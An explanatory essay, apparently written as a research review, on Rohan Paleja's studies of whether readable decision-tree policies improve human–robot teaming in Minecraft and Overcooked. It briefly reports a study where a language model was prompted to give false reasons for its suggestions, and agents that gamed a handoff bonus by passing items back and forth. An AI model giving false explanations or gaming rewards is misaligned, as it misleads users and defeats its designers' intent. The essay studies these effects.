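# Rohan Paleja on Whether Interpretability Improves Human–Machine Teaming

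## What Paleja claims, and the terms of the claim

Rohan Paleja is a roboticist who builds machines that work alongside people and have decision rules those people can read. He holds that reading these rules can make a team of people and machines work better or worse, and that researchers have to find out which by testing with the people who will use the machine. Paleja earned a doctorate in robotics at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2023 under Matthew Gombolay, then worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. He joined Purdue University as an assistant professor in autumn 2025 and directs a robotics laboratory there, according to the university's profile *Rohan Paleja*.

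Nearly all of the work is joint, and its claims about explanations have been qualified from the start. Paleja (2022), in *Mutual Understanding in Human-Machine Teaming*, a two-page outline of the doctoral project, set out to identify the contexts in which explanations help, which presumes that they don't help in others. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, found that explanations helped novices and hurt experts in the game Minecraft. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, appear to make a much stronger claim. They posited that successful teaming in the real world is "not feasible without the use of white-box methods", where white-box means readable. But in their own experiment, teams did better when the machine ran on an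 unreadable neural network. The claim and the result are compatible only if they concern different things, and explaining the difference requires some terms.

### The terms, and a robot in a kitchen

Human–machine teaming means a person and a machine acting over many steps toward a shared goal. It differs from the more familiar arrangement in which a machine gives advice and a person decides. A radiologist can set aside a suggested diagnosis and think, but someone who shares a workspace with a robot can't pause like this, because the robot keeps acting and each action changes what the person should do next. Paleja and colleagues made this distinction in the Minecraft paper. They noted that earlier studies had mostly given people a machine's recommendation on a classification problem, which left open whether interpretability helps teams.

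A machine's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but many now come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts the policy to get more reward. The result is usually a neural network, which is called a black-box policy because nobody can follow its many weighted sums by inspection. An interpretable, or white-box, policy has a structure that a person can read. In Paleja's work, this is nearly always a decision tree, in which a series of yes-or-no tests on the situation leads to a leaf that names an action.

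Suppose that a robot and a person must serve as much onion soup as they can. Paleja and colleagues use a video game of this sort, Overcooked-AI. They let the robot choose among whole errands, such as getting an onion, instead of single steps, because that keeps the trees small. An invented policy for such a robot might run:

- Is a soup ready in the pot?
  - Yes. Is the robot holding a dish?
    - Yes: take the soup.
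    - No: get a dish.
  - No. Is the robot holding an onion?
    - Yes: put the onion in the pot.
    - No: get an onion (90% of the time) or get a dish (10%).

These few lines contain the robot's whole policy. The last leaf holds probabilities instead of a single action, as the leaves do in the policies Paleja and colleagues trained for the game.

Reading them may improve a person's situational awareness, which researchers divide into three levels. Level 1 is knowing the present situation, for example, that the soup is ready and the robot's hands are empty. Level 2 is understanding why the machine acts as it does, for example, that the robot is heading for the dishes because the soup is ready. Level 3 is knowing what it will do next, which is to take the dish to the pot. When teammates also have the same expectations about roles and strategy, such as who fetches and who serves, they have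 a shared mental model.

### Readable models and explained ones

Explainable AI, or xAI, covers any technique meant to give people insight into a machine's decisions. Engineers can build the machine so that its policy is readable, like the tree above, or they can leave the neural network as it is and attach an explanation, typically by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Paleja's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), reserves "interpretability" for the readable model and "explainability" for the attached explanation, and advises against attached explanations wherever the stakes for people are high.

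The argument for that preference comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Paleja's papers follow it closely. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a complete account of its computation and could replace it. Any explanation that still needs its black box must therefore differ from it somewhere, and the reader does not know where. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten.

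Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. The software may use age and criminal record but never race. Because age and record correlate with race in the data, an explanatory model could imitate the software fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge would then have a false account of how the software reached its score. Similarly, in the kitchen, a neural network might get a dish whenever the soup is ready, while the attached explanation is that it gets a dish whenever the person steps back from the pot, because the two events usually happened together in the recorded games. A teammate who relied on that explanation would predict the network's action wrongly the first time only one of the events happened.

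Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be readable, though many researchers believe it. Simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of structured, meaningful features. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms it compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results, however, let the team correct problems in the data and improve its predictions significantly.

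The argument about faithfulness carries over to robots because it doesn't depend on the task. The argument about accuracy is weaker here. Rudin's cases are mostly predictions from tables of data, whereas a teammate's policy has to be learned by trial and error over long sequences of linked decisions. Paleja concedes that readable policies have often underperformed black boxes and do not suit the standard training methods. Those methods improve a model in small steps, but a yes-or-no test does not change gradually.

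Neural tree-based models are Paleja's answer to that problem. During training, each test in the tree produces a probability of "yes" instead of a verdict:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of observed features, w the weight on each, b a threshold, and α the steepness of the switch from no to yes. Because y varies smoothly with w and b, reinforcement learning can tune them as it would tune a neural network. A test that mixes every feature is hard to read, so the procedure keeps only the most influential feature at each test and rounds the probability to yes or no. The training signal still passes through as though no rounding had taken place. The result is an ordinary decision tree that serves as the policy itself. Other researchers have trained a network first and then fitted a tree to approximate it, and Rudin's objection applies to that approach.

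Paleja was still presenting this method on January 14, 2026, when he gave the seminar *Building Interpretability into Human-Aware Robots through Neural Tree-Based Models* at CERIAS, Purdue's centre for information security research. The dissertation uses "human-aware" to describe a robot with one tree for inferring what its human partner is doing and another for choosing an action to complement it. CERIAS listed the seminar without an abstract, but the title points to the same programme of work and gives no sign that his position had changed.

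### Three claims that run together

The case for interpretable machine teammates usually combines three claims into one: people will see what the machine is doing, and because of that, they will work with it better and can rely on it.

1. Understanding: people who can read a machine's policy understand the machine better.
2. Performance: people who understand the machine better achieve more with it.
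3. Assurance: people can check a readable policy before they use it, and have good reason to trust one that passes.

Understanding a robot's policy does not guarantee better team performance, partly because reading the policy takes attention. A cook who studies the robot's tree while orders pile up may understand the robot perfectly and still serve less soup. A player who already copes well gives up that attention for little benefit. The policy may also be poor. The tree above has no leaf for putting an onion on the counter for the robot's partner. If passing ingredients across the counter is faster, a person who has read the tree knows the robot will never do it, but can't benefit from knowing this without some way to change the tree. In the Overcooked experiment, Paleja found no direct benefit to team performance from seeing the policy. High scores don't prove understanding either, because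 a capable machine can raise the team's total by working around its partner.

Assurance, by contrast, takes place before deployment and often involves a different reader, such as an engineer with time to study the system. It includes verification and validation. Verification means establishing that a system meets its stated requirements, often by computation or proof. For example, a program can check the kitchen tree's four paths and confirm that the robot never tries to take soup without a dish. Validation is harder, because a person must judge whether the system, as specified, will do what its users want. A reader can follow every line of the kitchen tree and still miss a fault in it. While a full pot is cooking, no soup is ready, so a robot holding an onion will try to add it to the full pot. In 2024, Paleja and co-authors studied whether people catch such faults in specifications written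 in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

Trust is looser still, because people can trust a false explanation. The evidence comes from *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), the only work Paleja has co-written on this question that uses language models. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine themselves as reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. Some of the assistant's answers came with reasons, some came without, and some came with reasons that they had told the model to make false. Participants' trust did not differ significantly between types of answer when they rated the answers one at a time. When they ranked answers side by side, they placed those with false reasons below those with ordinary reasons, but above an answer that only claimed careful thought.

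Participants imagined a job, with nothing at stake, and reported their own trust. They were reading a model's prose about itself, which is an attached explanation rather than a readable policy. The result therefore does not transfer to decision trees, but it does show that a rise in trust is not by itself evidence that anyone has checked anything.

The two statements in the 2024 paper do not conflict if one is about performance and the other about assurance. The black-box teammates' higher scores concern performance. The statement that white-box methods are indispensable is most plausible as a claim about assurance, and Paleja and colleagues do single out healthcare and manufacturing, where accidents have serious consequences. But they present it as a premise, not a finding, and the reason they give just before it is that black boxes hinder the shared mental models on which high-performing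 teams depend. That reason is again about performance, and their own scores do not support it.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what

The dissertation's thesis statement is that giving robots "effective communication abilities" produces "higher-quality human-robot collaboration". It does not mention interpretability, but a readable policy is one of several channels of communication in the dissertation. Others include messages between robots and an interface through which a person edits the robot's policy. If communication that harms the team does not count as "effective", the statement could hardly turn out false. To make it informative, Paleja has to find out which communication works and for whom. He accordingly lists evaluating how readable policies can benefit a human teammate among the challenges the thesis must meet.

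In the chapter on limitations, Paleja writes that interpretability is "a subjective concept that is person-specific" and that its usefulness depends on the domain and the task. For example, an ordinary user may get little from a decision tree that outputs a steering angle, because the angle is a prediction about the next instant. An engineer looking for an unsafe rule might get much more from it, though Paleja had not tested this. Even a tree that outputs higher-level actions may be unsuitable during a shared task, since it takes time to read and two trees at once overload people. Paleja suggests that a robot might communicate less when it is behaving as expected or when its partner is busy.

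Paleja's remark fits a little awkwardly with the dissertation's earlier definition, on which a model is interpretable if a human can "easily trace decisions from input to output", because that definition doesn't specify which human or how much time they have. Rudin had already denied that there could be an all-purpose definition, because interpretability varies with the domain. Paleja's remark makes it vary with the reader as well. On that view, "decision trees are interpretable" is incomplete. A tree with two hundred leaves has the same form as the kitchen tree, but no cook could use it. The kitchen tree itself may be obvious to an engineer at a desk and useless to someone who is busy cooking and has never seen a branching diagram. Before anyone can test whether a policy is interpretable, they have to name a user and a task, and usually a time limit.

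The same point limits what the experiments can establish. Paleja acknowledges that most participants were university students working with simulated machines. He also warns that researchers may wrongly conclude from too short a study that an explanation does not help, because people need time to form a shared mental model and a plan for working together. The warning is fair, but it is also convenient, since a defender of readable policies could blame any disappointing result on too few rounds of play. It becomes more convincing only if someone runs a longer study and the benefit appears.

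## Understanding a machine teammate and working well with it: the Minecraft experiments

Paleja and colleagues studied understanding and performance in two separate experiments in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things out of blocks. In one, people watched a human player and a simulated robot work together, then answered questions about the robot. In the other, people were timed as they worked with the robot themselves. Explanations of the robot's policy clearly helped the watchers understand the robot, but sped up some players and slowed others down.

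### The house and the helper

The team had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces, including planks, stone, stairs, doors and fencing. Only the human could build. The robot could chop wood, mine stone and craft planks, sticks and tools, and it left its surplus in a chest for the human. The two could not chat, but the human had a window showing the game from the robot's point of view.

Two decision trees with four leaves each controlled the helper. One predicted what the human was doing, such as building or chopping wood. The other used that prediction to choose the helper's next job, and it had five versions for different phases of the build. The researchers wrote all the trees by hand as stand-ins for trees that a machine might learn. They tuned the trees in a pilot with 30 people to make the helper highly cooperative.

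They then compared three displays. With no explanation, people had only the two views of the game. With a status explanation, they also saw a short phrase from the leaf the helper had reached, such as "Chop Birch Wood". With a tree explanation, they saw the whole tree with the current path highlighted, so they could also work out what would make the helper do something else.

### What the watchers understood

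In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted them with a multiple-choice quiz. This is a standard way to measure situational awareness. The screen goes blank during the questions, so people have to answer from memory.

Level 1 questions covered the present situation, such as how much wood was in the chest. Level 2 questions covered the reasons for the helper's behaviour, such as whether it could craft an axe under its current policy or whether it took account of what the human was doing. At level 3, people had to predict the helper's next action or choose what they would do to get it to chop wood.

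Neither explanation made a significant difference at level 1, where the two views of the game seem to have been enough. At level 2 the displays differed strongly (χ²(2) = 34.2, p < 0.001). Both explanations did better than no explanation, and the tree did better than the phrase. The difference was smaller at level 3 (F(2, 94) = 4.01, p < 0.05), where only the tree was significantly better than no explanation. Here p, which is calculated from statistics such as χ², F and t, is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the displays had no effect. Researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant.

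This is good evidence that people can read a small tree and use it to predict what a machine will do, but the conditions were close to a best case. The level 2 questions are about which facts the policy considers and which actions it allows. The tree shows both, so anyone who remembers the diagram can answer them. The trees were also tiny, and participants only watched, without having to build a house at the same time.

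### What the players achieved

The second study had 30 participants aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Each built the house alone, then three more times with the helper, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them they would play with three different robots, but the program was the same every time. The explanations covered the helper's choice of action for all participants, and for half of them also covered its guess about the human.

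The solo building times fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices, and analysed each group separately. The novices' times with the helper depended on the display (F(2, 22) = 4.67, p < 0.05). They finished sooner with status phrases than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree was not significantly faster than no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05). They were also slower when the display included the helper's guess about them than when it showed only the choice of action (F(1, 15) = 5.27, p < 0.05). Including the guess made no significant difference to novices' times.

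Paleja and colleagues explain these results by how much attention each explanation requires. A novice can read a status phrase at a glance and learn something useful from it. A tree takes more effort to read, which cancels the benefit. Experts already know roughly what to expect from a cooperative helper, so even an accurate account of its policy mostly distracts them, and a longer account distracts them more.

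This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure attention. Their closest measure was a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, which showed no significant difference between displays or between amounts of information. That result fits poorly with a theory of information overload but doesn't refute it, since a sample of 30 could easily miss a modest difference, and people may respond to a distraction by taking longer instead of working harder. The experts' delay could also have a different cause. A player who can see what makes the helper chop wood may take extra steps to trigger it, and lose time that way even if reading the tree doesn't distract them. Eye-tracking and a record of each player's actions would help distinguish these explanations.

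In other kinds of work, keeping track of the machine seems to take less attention away from the task. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on letting people see into a machine's workings. When people were supervising a machine or responding to its proposals, this tended to improve their awareness and performance without adding to their workload. Following what the machine is doing is a large part of those jobs, whereas a Minecraft player has to do it while building a house.

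### Better ratings without better times

After each build, the players rated the helper. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, so the researchers pooled them. Players rated the helper with the tree as more intelligent than the helper with no explanation (χ²(2) = 8.02, p < 0.05). They also felt closer to it (F(2, 56) = 7.29, p < 0.01) and reported a better working alliance (F(2, 56) = 4.08, p < 0.05). They gave it higher marks for positive teammate traits, though that result is right on the threshold of significance (F(2, 56) = 3.16).

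Players trusted the helper more with the tree only if their display left out the helper's guess about them (F(2, 28) = 3.55, p < 0.05). Paleja and colleagues write in their discussion that all users found the helper with the tree more trustworthy, which goes beyond their analysis.

All of these ratings were for the same program, but players thought it was more intelligent when they could see its tree. The tree didn't make novices any faster, and explanations made experts slower. A company that surveyed its users would choose the tree, while one that timed them would choose status phrases for novices and no explanation for experts. Someone may reasonably prefer a teammate they can follow even if the house takes longer to build, but the players' ratings are a poor guide to how fast the team works.

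### Which conclusions survive

Different people took the quizzes and built the houses, so the two studies together do not show that people understood the helper better but worked no better with it. Paleja and colleagues labelled each display in the building study with the level of awareness it had produced in the quiz study. They did not quiz the builders, because interruptions would have disturbed the work. A busy novice may have barely looked at the tree. If so, the tree failed because it never improved the novice's understanding, and the result does not show whether understanding is useful.

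For the same reason, the study doesn't show that status phrases helped novices by making them more aware. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. But that may be because skilled people are both more aware and faster, in which case a display could raise awareness without raising speed.

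The evidence for a split between novices and experts is also weaker than it looks. The researchers divided the participants after seeing the clusters in the data, but they used solo times from before anyone saw an explanation, so the displays can't have affected who counted as an expert. The groups were small, though, and three displays can be shown in six orders. With 13 novices, one display could easily have come later on average by chance, when players had had more practice. The experts' t of 2.09 barely passes the threshold of about 2.03. It comes from comparing the two kinds of explanation, combined, with no explanation, so it doesn't show which kind did the harm. "Novice" here means a slower builder with at least 20 hours of play, so real beginners might respond differently.

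Finally, the helper already cooperated and acted sensibly, and players couldn't edit its policy, so they had little to gain by studying it. If the helper had been unreliable or had followed an unexpected strategy, reading its tree might have been worth the time.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) object that findings from a hand-written policy in a custom-made task may not apply well to machines that learn. They tested 38 people in Overcooked-AI, a soup-making game, with a learned policy that picks one errand at a time. Some participants read the current errand, some heard it spoken, and some received no explanation. Performance did not differ significantly, though people with explanations tended to improve faster. Spoken explanations, but not text, weakened people's sense of a bond with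 the machine, so explanations can also make people like a machine less. Most participants were experienced gamers, so the study is not a good test of whether status messages help novices.

The quiz result therefore supports a conclusion only about people who are free to watch. The gap between ratings and speed is the best-supported result, because both measures came from the same people and the same builds. The opposite effects on novices and experts are a hypothesis that needs a larger study designed to test it. Paleja and colleagues are right that explanations don't help every team, but their claim that experts slowed down because of "the cost of paying attention" remains a conjecture.

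### Does timing explain the difference?

If reading an explanation uses up attention, it should do the most harm when people have the least time, and little harm when they read it before they start. Two other studies looked at situations close to these extremes.

Paleja co-authored the faster study, *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication in Rapid, Proximate Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lee, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It paired people with a robot arm in a version of table-tennis doubles in which either partner could return the ball. The human had about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to play a ball or leave it. In some rounds, the robot called out "Mine" or "Got it" whenever it was going to try for a ball. Among the 42 people in the analysis, these calls lowered the team's score (F(1, 123) = 4.514, p = 0.037) and made people feel less safe (F(1, 124) = 7.070, p = 0.009). They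 had no significant effect on trust.

The researchers suggest that the calls overloaded people who were already tracking the ball and deciding who should hit it. But the calls did harm mainly in rounds where the robot played badly (p = 0.047 for the interaction). Overload alone doesn't explain that, because a call takes as long to process whether the robot is good or bad. Perhaps people left the ball to a robot that was likely to miss. In its low-skill setting, the robot returned only about 30% of the balls in the shared zone, compared with 65% in its high-skill setting. People left more shared balls to the robot when it called, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so this explanation is also unproven. Whatever the cause, a shout of "Mine" announces a single action without revealing the policy behind it.

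In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) instead had some participants read about the machine before the task. Sixty people flew simulated surveillance missions alongside a computer-controlled aircraft, earning points for identifying targets and their weapons. Beforehand, 20 of them read a six-page document about how the machine made decisions and what it was good and bad at, 20 had a practice round with it, and 20 did neither.

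The readers were the quickest to adopt a sensible division of labour, in which the machine did the dangerous work of identifying weapons because its aircraft was harder to damage. Many then stuck to it too rigidly, leaving all the risk to the machine. This protected their own aircraft but lost them the bonus for finishing early, which a team could earn only if the human also took some risks. Average scores were almost the same, at 1287 for readers, 1295 for those who had practised and 1275 for the rest. The groups did not differ significantly on a short quiz about the machine's behaviour either.

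The studies fit the idea that timing matters. Information that arrived within a fraction of a second of the decision did harm, information on screen throughout the task had mixed effects, and information that people read in advance did not lower scores. Fernandes and Sardinha also found in a pilot that people struggled to follow explanations that updated at every step of the game, so they limited explanations to moments that mattered for coordination. The pilot finding fits Paleja's suggestion that a robot should communicate less when its partner is busy.

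But timing can't be the whole explanation, because novices and experts in Minecraft saw status phrases at the same points in the task and only the novices clearly benefited. What people already know must matter too. The studies also gave people different information. Bowers and colleagues described the machine's strengths and weaknesses, which many participants found useful, and provided the exact formulas it used to set priorities, which most found too complex to use during play. Those participants could act on what they had read by giving the machine orders, whereas Minecraft players could influence the helper only by changing what they did themselves.

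Reading in advance also does not seem to be enough to improve results. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could use the information, which supports Paleja's warning about short experiments. Yet in the Overcooked experiment, which used repeated games, seeing the tree still did not improve results. To test the effect of timing directly, researchers could give players of the same game the same tree, either before or during play, and then quiz them on what they had understood.

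## Seeing a teammate's policy and being able to change it: the Overcooked experiment

The Minecraft players had to read the helper's tree while building a house, and they could not change it. Paleja and colleagues removed both limits in their 2024 experiment with the soup-making game Overcooked-AI. People saw the machine's tree between rounds, when they had nothing else to do, and some of them could rewrite it. Seeing the tree did not raise scores, but rewriting it raised them in one of the two kitchens. A neural network that nobody could read scored higher in both kitchens, though the difference was not significant in the one where rewriting helped.

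### Teammates that work alone

The experiment began with a complaint that machines trained as teammates avoid teamwork. Paleja and colleagues first tried a machine released with *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which introduced Overcooked-AI. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a person began passing ingredients over the central counter to save walking. The machine stood still for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored 0. When the person instead adapted to the machine and each player fetched ingredients alone, the team scored 40.

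Their other example is a kitchen called Optional Collaboration. A soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a single-ingredient soup earns 30, but mixing means passing ingredients across a counter, which takes time. Two scripted players that shared ingredients scored 408, and two that worked alone scored 306. A trained neural network scored about 295 with a simulated partner, and people who played with it could not score much higher than the scripted players that worked alone.

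The network came from Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains one machine to play well with a large population of simulated partners. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found that machines trained this way scored higher with people than those trained by earlier methods, and that people preferred them. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the network learned to work alone because about a third of its practice partners acted at random, but they did not retrain it without those partners to check. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) suggests a different cause for a similar failure, in which a machine of this type spoiled a person's plan to cook tomato soup because its practice partners had only ever made onion soup.

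The score of 408 came from two programs following the same plan. It shows what is possible in that kitchen, but a person with an ideal machine partner might score less.

### How a tree learns

Paleja and colleagues wanted a teammate whose strategy people could read and correct, so they trained decision trees with Paleja's soft tests, which give a probability of "yes" instead of a definite yes or no. For example, a test might have a steepness of 1, a threshold of 1, and weights of 2 on "a soup is ready" and 0.3 on "the partner is holding a dish". If a soup is ready and the partner's hands are empty, the features are x = (1, 0) and their weighted sum is 2, which exceeds the threshold by 1. The probability of "yes" is then y = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73.

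This test is hard to put into words because it depends on both features. Hardening keeps only the feature with the largest weight, which leaves 2x₁ − 1. The result is "yes" whenever that is above zero, which happens when feature 1 is above 0.5. Since features in this game are either 0 or 1, "yes" now means that a soup is ready.

Earlier researchers hardened their trees after training, which can change what a tree does. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.8. The soft test favours "yes" only when both features are true (y is then about 0.57). The hardened test checks only whether feature 1 is above 1.33, which never happens, so the result is always "no".

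*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by hardening the tree throughout training. The policy always acts on the hard tests, so its rewards reflect the tree that people will read. Training treats the tests as soft only when adjusting the weights. This is an approximation, since a small change in a weight usually has no effect on a hard test.

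Decision trees would be easier to read if each leaf named a single action instead of holding probabilities, but Paleja and colleagues could not train such trees to perform as well. They compromised by penalising leaves that spread probability over many actions.

Small trees also trained badly, so the researchers started with a 256-leaf tree and pruned it. Their program works down from the top of the tree, tracking which values each feature can still have. If one test has shown that a soup is ready, a later test of the same fact can have only one result, so the program deletes the other branch. It also deletes branches that depend on impossible values, such as a feature above 1.33. The pruned tree behaves exactly as the large one did.

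Very little was left of the trees, which had three leaves for one kitchen and two for the other. The two-leaf tree used only one of the 13 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen available to the machine.

### Five groups, two kitchens

The researchers randomly assigned 50 people, aged 18 to 32, to five groups of ten.

| Group | Machine's policy | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person could rewrite the tree, then saw the result |
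| Retraining | Tree | The machine trained for five minutes using the person's recent play, then the person saw its tree |
| Viewing | Tree | The person saw the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden | The same tree as in the viewing group | The person saw nothing |
| Network | Neural network from Fictitious Co-Play | The person saw nothing |

Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass each other items. In Optional Collaboration, they can cook together or alone. The researchers asked people to aim for the highest possible score in the last round, and made both players move simultaneously so that the machine could not win by speed alone. Editors had no time limit. They could change the tree's tests, actions and action probabilities, and expand it to 16 leaves.

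### Viewing and editing

The cleanest comparison is between the viewing and hidden groups, because their machines followed identical policies and only the viewing group could read them. Seeing the policy did not directly improve performance in either kitchen.

Distraction is unlikely to explain the result, since nobody had to read and cook at once. The trees may have contained too little information to help. In Forced Coordination, the whole policy depended on one question, which an attentive player could probably work out by watching. Viewers also couldn't fix a bad policy, only adapt to it. The groups were also small, with ten people in each. At that size, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is evidence against a dramatic benefit from viewing these trees, but the experiment could easily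 have missed a modest one.

In Optional Collaboration, the editing group outscored the viewing, hidden and retraining groups when comparing each person's best round (p < 0.05 for each). In the last round, whose score people were trying to maximise, the editing group significantly outscored only the viewing group.

Editing gave no such advantage in Forced Coordination. The network group outscored every other group, and the difference was more statistically significant for the editors (p < 0.001) than for the hidden group (p < 0.05). Since the groups were the same size, this implies that editors tended to rank slightly below people who had never seen the tree. Yet in the last two rounds, several editors beat the network group's best score. Editing seems to have let some people build an excellent teammate while others made theirs worse. Usability ratings of the editing interface also varied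 widely, with a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 28.

The starting trees may explain why results differed between the kitchens. In simulation, the tree for Optional Collaboration averaged 171 points, far below the 306 that two solo scripts scored, so even a crude fix could raise the score a lot. The tree for Forced Coordination averaged 315 and probably left less room for easy improvements.

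People who were familiar with decision trees improved more over the rounds in Optional Collaboration (p < 0.01) and scored higher in the last round. Paleja and colleagues take this as a sign that readable models may suit people with an engineering background. But the analysis of last-round scores covered all five groups, including two that never saw a tree, so familiarity with trees may just reflect general technical skill. To show that familiarity helps people use a readable policy, the researchers would need to find a larger effect among editors and viewers than among everyone else.

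### What the network's win means

The network's better results with human teammates are weak evidence against readable policies in general, because it already performed better with simulated partners. With those partners, it averaged 403 compared with the tree's 315 in Forced Coordination, and 295 compared with 171 in Optional Collaboration. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge this.

The training also differed. Each tree learned alongside a single partner that was learning at the same time, while the network practised with 96 varied partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* had already warned that machines trained together can develop habits that fail with a human. Strouse found that training a machine with a varied population made it a better partner for people than training it with copies of itself. So some of the network's lead may have come from its practice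 partners, an advantage that a tree trained the same way would also have had. A fairer test would train both kinds of policy under both schemes. It would also train several of each, because people in this experiment met only one starting tree and one network per kitchen.

The comparison still matters to someone choosing a teammate, because readable policies are at a disadvantage if they are harder to train well. Paleja and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between explainability and interactivity on one side and ease of training on the other. None of the groups came near the cooperative script's score of 408 in Optional Collaboration, so the network did not solve the problem of solo play either.

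### Two accounts of the same experiment

Paleja's 2023 dissertation also describes this experiment, with some differences. In the dissertation, people in Optional Collaboration rated the visible tree more positively than the hidden one (p < 0.05), a result the 2024 paper does not report. If the difference is real, it repeats the Minecraft pattern, in which people had a higher opinion of a machine they could read but did not work any faster with it.

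People's descriptions of their machines show the same pattern. In Optional Collaboration, 24% of the viewing group's descriptions were positive, compared with 6% in the hidden group. About half of the editors' descriptions in that kitchen were negative, compared with 19% in the network group, although the paper found no significant difference between the two groups' questionnaire ratings. Perhaps people who have to repair a machine notice more of its faults.

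The accounts also differ on which groups improved with practice. In both, the editing and retraining groups improved significantly between the first and last rounds of Optional Collaboration. For Forced Coordination, the dissertation reports a significant improvement in the network group (p < 0.05), while the paper reports none in any group. This may be because the paper used a stricter threshold of 0.01 to allow for testing five groups.

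Neither version shows that editing makes a team learn faster than other arrangements. Two groups can improve by similar amounts even if only one group's gain is statistically significant. Paleja reports in the dissertation that the amount of improvement did not differ significantly between groups in either kitchen.

### Whether teams need readable policies

These scores don't support the paper's premise that real-world teaming needs white-box methods, since people who could read the policy did no better than people who could not. But the scores can't refute the premise either, because they come from a game about making soup, and the premise is about hospitals and factories, where a mistake may injure someone.

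The experiment better supports a different argument, that people can correct a policy they can read. Editors started with a poor teammate and improved it, at least in one kitchen. This doesn't make readable policies necessary, since a person might instead choose among several networks with different habits, or tell a machine in ordinary language what to do. No group in the experiment could steer a network, so it's unclear how much of the editors' gain depended on reading the tree. Paleja and colleagues suggest that language may be easier to use than their tree editor.

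They respond to the network's success by calling for readable policies that start out as capable as black boxes, training methods that produce cooperation instead of parallel solo play, and editing interfaces that suit people of varying ability. This treats the performance gap as an engineering problem, which is reasonable given how unequal the comparison was. But it also makes the premise depend on methods that did not yet exist when they stated it.

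They also ask for studies with more rounds, citing a 1965 model by the psychologist Bruce Tuckman in which new teams often get worse before they get better. Editors' scores in Forced Coordination roughly fit that pattern, falling after the first round and later rising. The editors may have been working out roles with the machine, as in Tuckman's model, but they may also have broken the tree with their first edits and then fixed it.

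Paleja's warning that a short trial can make a useful explanation look useless is therefore most convincing for editing, which takes trial and error. It is much less convincing for viewing, because people don't need ten rounds to understand a tree with three leaves. Extra rounds would also give the group that couldn't see the tree time to work out the policy by watching their teammate, so a longer study could shrink the advantage of seeing the tree as easily as reveal one.

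### Training for teamwork without readable policies

Paleja's group has since returned to the problem of machines that work alone, using neural networks instead of trees. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026), both at Purdue, trained the networks to cooperate by changing what they are rewarded for. Putting an onion where a partner can reach it normally earns nothing until the partner uses it. The new method gives a machine in training a small extra reward when its action makes a teammate more likely to take a useful step soon afterwards. A separate network learns to recognise which of five practice teams the current play resembles, and the machine earns more for steering play towards the habits of the better teams.

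A simpler scheme that gave a bonus for every handoff lowered scores. In a three-player kitchen where ingredients have to pass down a line, machines trained with the bonus averaged 48 points, compared with 105 for machines trained the same way without it. Some of those trained with the bonus had learned to pass items back and forth to collect it.

Thirty people then played with the new machine and with two others trained mainly on varied partners. Ten of them played one-on-one with each machine, and the other 20 played in pairs with a machine as the third teammate. The new machine scored significantly higher than the other two in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. It averaged 251 points against 217 and 174 in the two-player version of the kitchen with the line, and 479 against 435 and 423 in the three-player version of Forced Coordination. Learned machines did worse than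 a hand-designed strategy in the three-player version of the kitchen with the line, and people trusted them less than they trusted their human teammates.

The participants received no information about the machines' policies, so the study did not test whether viewing or editing them helps. But it weakens one reason for making policies readable. In 2024, Paleja and colleagues offered editable trees as a remedy for solo play, and two years later Sheng and Paleja made progress on the same problem by changing only the training. They did not compare their machine with a tree or say that readable policies had become unnecessary.

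The reward for helping a teammate could in principle train a tree too. The steering would be harder to apply to a tree, because the finished machine also bases its actions on the recognising network's summary of recent play. That summary is a list of numbers with no plain meaning, so nobody could read a tree that tested them.

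## Verifying, checking and trusting readable policies before deployment

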